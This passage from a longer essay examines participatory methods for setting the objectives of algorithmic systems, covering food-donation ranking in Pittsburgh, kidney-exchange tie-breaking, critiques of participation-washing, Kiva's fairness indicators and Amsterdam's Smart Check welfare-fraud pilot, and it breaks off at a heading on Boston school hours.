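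The Indiana platform went live in April 2024. Its objective is easy to explain and comes with proofs, which a vote among 23 models lacks. But it gives all food-insecure people the same claim to food, whereas the participants in Pittsburgh wanted to give more to neighbourhoods with low incomes or few places to buy fresh food.

The Pittsburgh group was also small and unrepresentative. Only 15 participants finished all the individual sessions, although the models of the other eight still voted. All but one participant were white. Most were direct stakeholders. Nobody took part as a client of a food pantry, so the most important indirect stakeholders, the people who would eat the food, had no vote. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for clients, explaining that clients seldom know where the food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for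 them.

The process was useful to 412 Food Rescue even without the algorithm. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. Many participants came to trust the organisation more, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

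In 2019 Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use, but it is unclear whether the participants' models ever ranked a live donation. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, published by 412 Food Rescue's technology platform, Food Rescue Hero, traces the platform's work on choosing recipients to a partnership with Lee. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge describes the feature that followed, which suggests recipients based on several factors, including how long each has gone without a donation, but she does not mention individual models or votes. The feature may therefore use factors that participants considered important without using their votes.

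According to Ridge, the quarter of sites that had received the fewest deliveries before the feature launched now receive twice as many. That is encouraging, but sites with unusually few deliveries would probably have received more later anyway, and Ridge does not say how deliveries to other sites changed.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in medicine, where the stakes are higher, but asked members of the public instead of the people directly affected. They studied exchanges for patients who have a willing living donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such patients can swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants.

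Sometimes several sets are equally good. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two others have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both. Ordinary software picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to base the choice on people's values.

They began by asking 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not consider. Eighty said it should consider age, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example. The researchers kept the three most popular categories and reduced each to two possibilities:

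- The patient is 30 or 70 years old.
- Before diagnosis, the patient had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day.
- The patient is otherwise healthy or has skin cancer in remission.

This gave eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs, taking seven minutes on average. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the one used in Pittsburgh but gives each kind of patient a score p, so that

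P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that a randomly chosen participant would prefer the healthy one 81% of the time (1/1.236). The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer scored 0.003.

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then searches all the solutions with that many transplants for the one with the highest total score. It therefore never reduces the number of transplants to help a preferred patient. Freedman and colleagues had only asked people to choose between one patient and another, and thought it would be wrong to use the answers to weigh one patient against two.

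In simulations of five years of matching, both versions of the software matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary version matched every kind of patient at roughly that rate, while the adapted version matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the difference fell on patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor with type AB. For those patients, the way the software broke ties had a large effect on whether they got a kidney.

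When the researchers replaced the exact scores with almost equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the matches barely changed. Errors in the scores are therefore fairly harmless here unless they change the order.

Freedman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The participants were online workers, not patients, donors or surgeons, and they had no expert advice on questions like how serious skin cancer in remission is.

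### How well do the answers capture people's values?

In both studies, the researchers decided which factors people could use to express their values. The Pittsburgh team kept only factors that people had often mentioned and that had reliable data, so the formula left out concerns that were rare or hard to measure. In the kidney study, 18 people said the policy should consider whether a patient has dependants, and five said it should not. Dependants were not among the top three factors, so a participant who cared most about them could not show it in any of the 28 comparisons.

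The way the researchers asked also changed the answers. When one staff member at 412 Food Rescue compared pairs of recipients, she thought about her daily work and prioritised travel time. When she wrote a rule, she prioritised income and poverty. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. It is hard to say which model was closer to her values, because the comparisons may have captured realistic judgement or just habit. If the researchers had used only one method, they would have missed one of these answers.

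People's answers also vary from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the pairs. In the larger of their two experiments, the 52 people whose answers they analysed gave the same answer about 99% of the time when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. On three more controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

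Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, not much higher than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, because even a perfectly consistent set of rules produced models that agreed 89% of the time.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), confirmed the pattern. The 404 people analysed each completed three to five sessions, and they changed their answers to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models of the least consistent people had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the most consistent people. For the least consistent group, the models also tended to become less accurate over time.

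This is a difficulty for the method because participants' guidance matters most in close cases. When everyone agrees on which of two patients to choose, no formula is needed. Close cases also provide the most information about how a person trades one value against another, but people's answers to them are the least reliable.

Whether to correct for a change in people's answers depends on why it happened. Some people in the 2025 study relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

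People's moral choices may also be too complicated or changeable for a simple model to capture. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their choices between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Someone might, for example, ignore moderate drinking but count heavy drinking strongly against a patient. Four people changed their minds during the interview. The Pittsburgh researchers, however, tried more complicated models and found that weighted sums predicted people's answers best, perhaps because a hundred or so answers are too few to fit a more complicated one.

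These findings are a stronger objection to a single short survey than to a longer process. One volunteer in Pittsburgh noticed while writing his rule that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. He decided that size should not matter, then checked whether he could stick to this in a new set of comparisons. His final model reflected a considered view, which seven minutes of comparisons would probably not have produced.

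Combining many people's answers also helps, because random changes tend to cancel out. This works less well when a few people hold most of the power. If each of the three staff models had an independent 20% chance of reversing its preference between two recipients after another session, there would be a 49% chance of at least one reversal, and each reversal would switch 15 of the 100 votes.

Experts who write an objective may be just as inconsistent, but these studies tested only members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might be more consistent. The city could easily check how consistent its own applicants and analysts are by asking them the same questions twice, a few weeks apart.

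### Choosing a way to combine the answers

Even if every model were accurate, the city would still need an aggregation rule, and every rule has drawbacks. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it is simple and works well even when the models are slightly wrong. It also respects unanimity, since an option that every model ranks above another always gets more points. But it gives no special protection to minorities. If the city gave equal votes to 95 applicants without children and five with children, the five could lose every time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that combining moral preferences can dilute minority opinions in this way.

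A voting rule can also reward dishonesty. In the example with the youth club, staff and donors could help the church pantry by ranking the shelter last. The shelter would then have 86 points, and the church pantry would win with 114. Lee and colleagues argue that manipulation is very unlikely in their system, because each participant submits one model that votes on thousands of unpredictable donations. This argument is convincing about most volunteers but less so about a recipient organisation, whose size and neighbourhood rarely change. Such an organisation could gain from a model that favours organisations of its own size in neighbourhoods like its own.

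Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, have recently taken up these questions. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, when deciding whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

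This work has exposed a flaw in the standard method for language models, which fits a single formula to many people's pooled comparisons. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that when the formula is a weighted sum of features, it can violate unanimity by ranking one option below another even though everyone prefers the first. The method fits all the comparisons together, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit others better. WeBuildAI, which Procaccia also worked on, rules out this failure by using separate models and a Borda vote.

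Ge and colleagues also designed rules that do respect unanimity. These rules still have to give up some conditions to satisfy others, so choosing between them is partly a value judgement, like choosing a fairness metric. Participants could help to make that judgement, but they need to know what the alternatives are. In Pittsburgh, people generally liked the Borda rule, and several called it democratic. But when the researchers asked about other ways of combining the models, three participants found it hard to think of any, and one said that he was "okay with it" for that reason. The city could instead show people which of last year's applicants would have received a flat under two or three different rules, and ask which rule they preferred.

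## Objections to participation, and how much say participants get

The participants in Pittsburgh gave 412 Food Rescue many hours of work, and many of them came to trust it more, but it may never have used their models to decide where a real donation went. Some critics of participatory AI argue that organisations often collect people's labour and approval while keeping the power to decide. Other critics think public institutions should keep that power because they have to answer for the results.

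### Labour and approval without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", where an organisation uses the language of participation to make a project look democratic although the people involved gain little from it. They point out that machine learning already depends on extensive participation. People who identify photos to prove to a website that they are human may be labelling data, and drivers who use Google Maps supply the movement data it uses to predict traffic. Most participants are unpaid, and many do not know they are contributing.

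Even people who know they are contributing may have no influence. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to build ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that helped to launch modern image recognition. Checking pictures gave these workers no say in what anyone would build with the collection.

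Consultation can be just as empty. In urban planning, some cities require developers to hold a workshop with residents before they can get a permit. Sloane and colleagues warn that such workshops can become a performance, in which the experts listen politely and change nothing. They also see a conflict between participation and how technology companies make money. A company wants to sell the same product in many places without its costs rising in proportion, but participation has to start again in each place. A firm that developed housing software with applicants in one city and then sold it to fifty others would have little commercial reason to repeat the workshops.

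Birhane and colleagues trace the problem back to the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which gave their orders an appearance of local consent. A French protest poster from 1968 conjugates "to participate" (I participate, you participate, and so on) and ends with "they profit".

Even a project that participants run themselves can end up benefiting someone else. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, produced tests of machine translation from English into 39 African languages. Members moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could use the results to build profitable products and leave the speakers of these languages with little.

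These critics all still support participation. Sloane and colleagues ask organisations to seek consent, pay people for their labour, offer alternatives to those who decline, and set aside money for long-term partnerships. Some communities have already won better terms. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the recordings with companies. They insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on the recordings and be the first to benefit from it. They could enforce these terms because they held recordings that the companies wanted, but Ruth, Omar and Lena have no similar leverage over the city.

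An AI researcher defended more modest participation, telling Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and arguing that this was better than nothing. Sometimes it is, as when Wikipedia organisers got vandals filtered out of their suggestions without needing formal power. Delgado and colleagues reply that token participation can be worse than none if it strengthens existing hierarchies or replaces something more meaningful. A two-hour workshop might uncover a fault in the shelter records, but it would leave applicants worse off if the city offered it instead of a right of appeal.

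### The case for experts and elected bodies

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to participation for nearly the opposite reason. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he rejects the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections, the first being that the demand rests on weak grounds, and he worries about adding another layer of bureaucracy. According to *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, he would leave the task to existing political institutions.

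In the city with two flats, there is a good case for letting the city council choose the formula instead of the applicants. The council answers to every resident. If its formula treats Lena unfairly, she can complain to her councillor, go to court or vote for someone else. If twelve applicants chose the formula at a workshop, she has no way to remove them, and they may have favoured people in their own position. Unlike the applicants, the council also has to weigh housing against everything else in its budget.

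Participation also takes a lot of time and money. The 29 people who finished the assembly in Snohomish County gave about 40 hours each, or about 1,160 in total, and wrote only general policy. A county with dozens of automated systems could not repeat this for each one. Some residents might also prefer the city to spend the money on a third flat.

The people who take part are rarely typical. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that participatory projects tend to leave out the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or do not know the right people. Organised groups can exploit this. A landlords' association can pay someone to attend every meeting, but a mother living in a shelter cannot, so giving the meeting more power would make her position worse.

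Birhane and colleagues support participation but accept part of this argument. They say participatory projects run by companies cannot substitute for democratic politics, especially in matters such as law enforcement, where the state can use force.

Institutions can also represent people who lack the time or expertise to represent themselves. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch municipality where caseworkers use software called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The eight participants were municipal staff, members of civil society organisations, and ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints against the municipality. They mapped how the software fits into the welfare system and found dangers that the municipality's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including that people might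 be unable to contest a wrong decision.

De Troya and colleagues explain that people can know a system has harmed them and still need legal or technical help to prove it. The municipality could ignore a workshop, but it has to cooperate with an ombudsman's investigation. Nobody took part in the study as a benefit claimant, so it cannot show what claimants would have noticed that the others missed.

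In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as plausible at first glance but mistaken. One weakness of the case for institutions is that it tends to compare actual participation with an ideal of government. Councillors seldom see the choices inside a specification, so without participation an analyst or a software supplier may in practice make them, and Lena cannot vote them out either.

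Expertise does not settle the matter, because analysts can work out whom each weighting would house but not which weighting is right.

The objection about cost is stronger, but it mainly shows that agencies should choose carefully when to involve people. A city could involve residents in designing software that allocates housing but not software that schedules road repairs.

The city could also combine the two approaches. A panel of applicants could set the weights, and the council could overrule the panel if it published its reasons. Elected officials would then remain accountable, but the more freely they overrule the panel, the closer the arrangement comes to the consultation that Sloane and colleagues criticise. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with software for welfare checks although an advisory council that included welfare recipients had objected.

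### An atlas of 131 projects

How much influence participants usually have is partly a question of fact. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) compiles a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. Many projects involved people at more than one stage, so the percentages for each stage add up to more than 100.

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
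|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Participants can change a specification without taking part in training, so these figures don't necessarily mean that engineers make the real decisions between discussions at the beginning and end of a project. If applicants persuaded the city to predict emergency room visits instead of shelter stays, they would have taken part only in problem formulation. The analysts could train the new model without them, and Lena would still move from last place to first. Lowering the rent subsidy's cut-off from 50% to 35% would admit her without any retraining.

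The workers who checked pictures for ImageNet contributed directly to training data but had no say in its use. The stage at which people took part is therefore a poor guide to how much power they had.

The figures also don't measure how common each kind of participation is. Mushkani started from an existing collection of 95 projects and added others, searching mainly in English and German. Half of the resulting 131 projects are in North America or Europe. Projects are easier to find if the organisation running them has communications staff or is legally required to publish details, so a small local project that works in another language could easily be missing.

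The entry requirements matter even more for the dispute about participation-washing. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and left out those that only tested a product on users or only made vague claims about participation. These rules excluded many cases of empty participation, so the atlas cannot show how common it is. Some of the remaining cases are also uncertain, and Mushkani marked 24 of them as candidates for further review.

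### What researchers and companies do

Delgado and colleagues provide better evidence for the first group of critics. They reviewed 80 papers about AI systems whose designers had used participatory methods. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, for instance how the system explains its results. Only eight let them comment on the type of model, the data it used, the objective or the thresholds. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 involved the same people more than once.

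None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether. This is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. Each paper had to describe the design of an AI system, and a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably never have produced such a paper. The child welfare workshops where people proposed alternatives with little or no technology might not have qualified either.

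Delgado and colleagues found mostly consultation in their review, while the largest group in Mushkani's atlas is 39 community-led projects. The difference is probably because Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects with a documented way for participants to influence them, while Delgado and colleagues concentrated on papers from computing conferences. The review is the better guide to what usually happens when researchers invite people to help design a system and then publish a paper about it.

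Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written some of these papers. Many had wanted to share more power but lacked the time, money or permission. Some had used stand-ins, such as teachers in place of children. One interviewee, who had worked on allocating resources, admitted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, which left out the groups the project was supposed to benefit.

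For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people working at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. Staff who wanted to involve the public often had to justify doing so by its effect on revenue, and it was seldom clear who was responsible for it. When companies consulted outsiders, they generally chose specialists over members of the public. One interviewee recalled taking participants' views back to the company and being told to "go back and get a different answer". Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in these labs was piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide.

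That anecdote is one person's account of one project, and the same person made many of the other harsh remarks that Groves and colleagues quote. The interviews also ended in January 2023, when chatbots had just become popular. But most of the interviewees were already interested in participation, and even they could describe few projects of their own. Labs may have done more than outsiders knew, since some interviewees said companies had little reason to publish such work and might regard their methods as trade secrets.

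Influence also depends on who hears about a project. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 projects recruited participants, and interviewed five AI researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. Far fewer recruited the people the system would make decisions about. Researchers usually did the recruiting, often through charities and other organisations.

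All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One left out an important group because ethics approval and other arrangements could have added years to the study, and regretted it. Another sometimes wrote to strangers to avoid "talking to the same people with the same interests". This was difficult, partly because some communities distrust universities that have treated them badly.

Three of the five said that organisations were no longer using the tools they had built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to another university, and in others the organisation had changed how it collected data. Participants can therefore get the formula they argued for and still see it go unused. The partner organisations sometimes benefited in other ways, such as through funding or better record-keeping.

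These studies are small, and they overlap. Kim and colleagues took some of their 37 projects from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues, and their collection includes both the Pittsburgh and the Wikipedia projects. The agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than if each team had examined different projects. All three teams also relied on researchers and professionals, who may remember a workshop more fondly than the people they invited do.

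### Employees who stand in for borrowers

A recent project at Kiva, an American non-profit, shows how staff can come to speak for the people affected. Lenders use Kiva's website to lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. The site's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers receive money.

For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops, each with two one-hour sessions, to find out how Kiva could tell whether these recommendations were fair. The co-designers were nine Kiva employees from five departments. Some worked on the software, while others dealt with lenders or with the local organisations that support borrowers.

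The employees pointed out that a large photograph of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to need, and that recommending loans similar to a lender's earlier ones could trap the lender in an "echo chamber". One suggested rotating the loans, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls so that every vendor gets a turn in the best spot. They also worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it decided for lenders which borrowers deserved help.

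But they saw borrowers' interests from inside the organisation. When Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues asked for three signs of fairness, one of the most popular answers was the rate at which visitors become lenders. Some employees reasoned that if lenders keep coming back, more borrowers will eventually receive loans. This is true of borrowers as a group, and Kiva also needs returning lenders to grow. But a woman whose loan has just expired without enough funding might not accept that rate as a measure of how fairly Kiva treated her.

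The employees also struggled to say how Kiva could measure whether people felt fairly treated. Borrowers could have helped, at least by describing what had seemed unfair to them.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain why they involved Kiva employees rather than lenders or borrowers. The employees will use the results through a planned dashboard, and they have experience weighing the interests of different groups. The researchers had no access to information about lenders for privacy reasons, and involving borrowers, whom Kiva has served in 79 countries, raises problems of language, logistics and ethics. They acknowledge that both groups would have added valuable perspectives, and suggest reaching them through local partners or letting them contribute online in their own time. Interviewing even twenty borrowers in one country would have helped to check the employees' assumptions.

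### Recording who had influence

The term "co-designed" can describe a project like the Māori recordings or one that held a two-hour workshop. Mushkani proposes that a project's record should at least state the stage at which people took part, which groups were involved, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. It should also state what participants asked for, including requests the organisation turned down, and who could refuse. The table applies these questions to four projects.

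| Project | Decision that was open | What participants asked for | What changed | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia recruitment | Whom the software should suggest, and how | No automatic invitations, no vandals, clearer explanations | The researchers changed the software on all three points | Organisers could ignore any suggestion |
| Pittsburgh food donations | How to rank recipients | More food for poorer areas, among other things | The researchers built and tested an algorithm, but it is unclear whether it ranked live donations | Dispatchers could overrule each recommendation |
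| Snohomish County assembly | What to recommend to the council | 35 recommendations on the use of AI | No known change in policy so far | The county council |
| Kiva | Which signs of fairness to monitor | Measures of loan funding and of lenders' behaviour, among others | The researchers plan a dashboard | Kiva |

The last column does not include the editors whom the software ranked, the people who ate the donated food or the borrowers on Kiva's website. Participants had the clearest effect on the software in the Wikipedia case, where they could also decline to use it.

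Researchers rarely report refusals to participate. Kim and colleagues found that their interviewees had many stories of failed recruitment that they had left out of their papers, and recommend that researchers publish them. If eight of the ten shelters the city approached had declined to join its workshops, that would be worth knowing, because the two that accepted might be the ones that already liked the scoring system.

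People who have a right to refuse must also be able to use it without losing access to the service. If the city let applicants opt out of scoring but offered flats only to people with a score, Lena could refuse only by giving up her chance of a home. She would need another route to a flat, such as an assessment by a caseworker, and the city would have to reserve some flats for people who chose it.

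## Can an ethical objective be fixed before use? Welfare checks in Amsterdam and school hours in Boston

Amsterdam and Boston each wrote an ethical aim into software and then abandoned the result. Amsterdam built a program to pick out welfare applications for investigation and stopped it after a trial in 2023. Boston used a computer to draw up a new school timetable in 2017 and withdrew it before it took effect. Both cities had consulted the people affected, but officials chose the software's aims.

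### Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can send anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, call the applicant in for a meeting or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay the applicant's payments.

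In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software to take over the caseworker's first look. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that the software would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. The city also had a strong reason to care about bias, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

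Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual features. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could still clear it.

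The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, some of which staff had labelled "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The records also differed from the applications the software would assess. More than half of the records carried the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Four answers to who was wronged

Amsterdam decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. It measured this by the false positive share, the fraction of each group that the software wrongly flags. It also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, but thought this reflected the software's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups.

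The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and wrote tests for it. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so city staff ran the tests and returned the totals. The results by nationality for the first version of the model were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
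| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

A Dutch applicant could complain that flags against Dutch people were more likely to be mistakes. A foreign applicant whose form had no errors could complain that the software was far more likely to flag it than a Dutch applicant's error-free form. Chouldechova's equation explains why both complaints would be correct.

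The size of the problem also depends on the measure. By the city's measure, foreign applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

The gap is wider on the second measure because 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of foreign applicants (the false positive share divided by the false positive rate). If the city had met its target exactly, with a false positive share of 13.7% in both groups, Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and foreign applicants with nothing to investigate a 34% chance. The city's definition of fairness therefore allowed a difference that many foreign applicants would probably have called unfair.

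If the staff who judged which applications deserved investigation were too suspicious of foreign applicants, the software wrongly flagged more of these applicants than the table shows.

### Reweighting the records

The city's data team tested the first model in May 2022 by running it on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also checked the caseworkers' record, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern: caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

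To correct the model, the team changed how much each training record counted. Suppose the city had 100 records of Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 records of non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The team could count each of the 40 as 1.25 records and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both add up to 50. It would count the remaining 60 Western applicants as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 each. Half of each group would then be investigation-worthy, and guessing an applicant's nationality from other information would not help the software predict who was.

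In testing, the method almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. The city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the software, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

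But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely to be flagged than other people, and reweighting made that difference substantially larger too. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, had warned the city about such problems. A model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, and a model corrected for that may be unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Nobody can test every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure.

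### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreign applicants. The software also sent more people to investigators than before, although the city had built it to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention.

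Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the cut-off of 0.56, which was too low for applicants who deserved investigation less often than the people in the training records. The Dutch column of the table shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 deserve an investigation, and the model makes 209 correct flags and 137 wrong ones. If only 200 of the next 1,000 deserve one, and the model still flags the same share of deserving applicants and the same share of undeserving ones, it makes 89 correct flags and 207 wrong ones. This leads to 296 investigations, compared with about 70 if caseworkers flag 7%.

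The team wanted to keep testing for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the Participation Council said

Amsterdam had a standing advisory committee on welfare, the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first showed them the plan in autumn 2021 and met them twice more. The members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop some that could introduce bias, including age. This was a lot of influence compared with most participatory AI projects.

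The members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent, and the city would have scored more than 1,550 honest applicants to look for them. Officials could reply that they were also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt to the city later.

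The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, and it went ahead. Elected councillors had little influence either, although the case for leaving such decisions to elected bodies assumes that officials consult them. Officials told the councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor for the Green Party, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked.

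The failed pilot proved the Participation Council only partly right. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, says that the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition. The members wrote their letter two months before the first bias test, so they saw this danger earlier than the experts who had approved the plan. Nothing on record suggests that they expected the bias to fall on women and Dutch nationals, or the software to increase the number of investigations. Their main argument also does not depend on the pilot's results. If Smart Check had worked perfectly, it would still have scored every applicant to find a few, and the members would presumably still have objected.

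Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the members would ever have approved. He thinks the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but that fear was reasonable after the childcare affair.

A better reply, from people who worked on Smart Check, is that caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated and adds that her group had always said so.

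This reply is a good argument for measuring what caseworkers do, which the city might never have done without the project. It is a weaker argument for the software, which showed a similar bias in the pilot and caused more investigations. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Biased enforcement is still a problem elsewhere in the country, with or without software. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

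Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as excessive paperwork and benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It could have used much of the same data, and a mistake would have meant an unnecessary letter to a resident instead of a home visit. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a legal ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked agencies to stop using them without waiting for the ban (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

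The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, explaining in Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. There is no sign that Smart Check was the reason. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to involving residents in AI projects, the city credits the Participation Council's members with "valuable input" on Smart Check but leaves out that they asked for the project to stop, so a reader would think the consultation had been successful.

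### School hours in Boston

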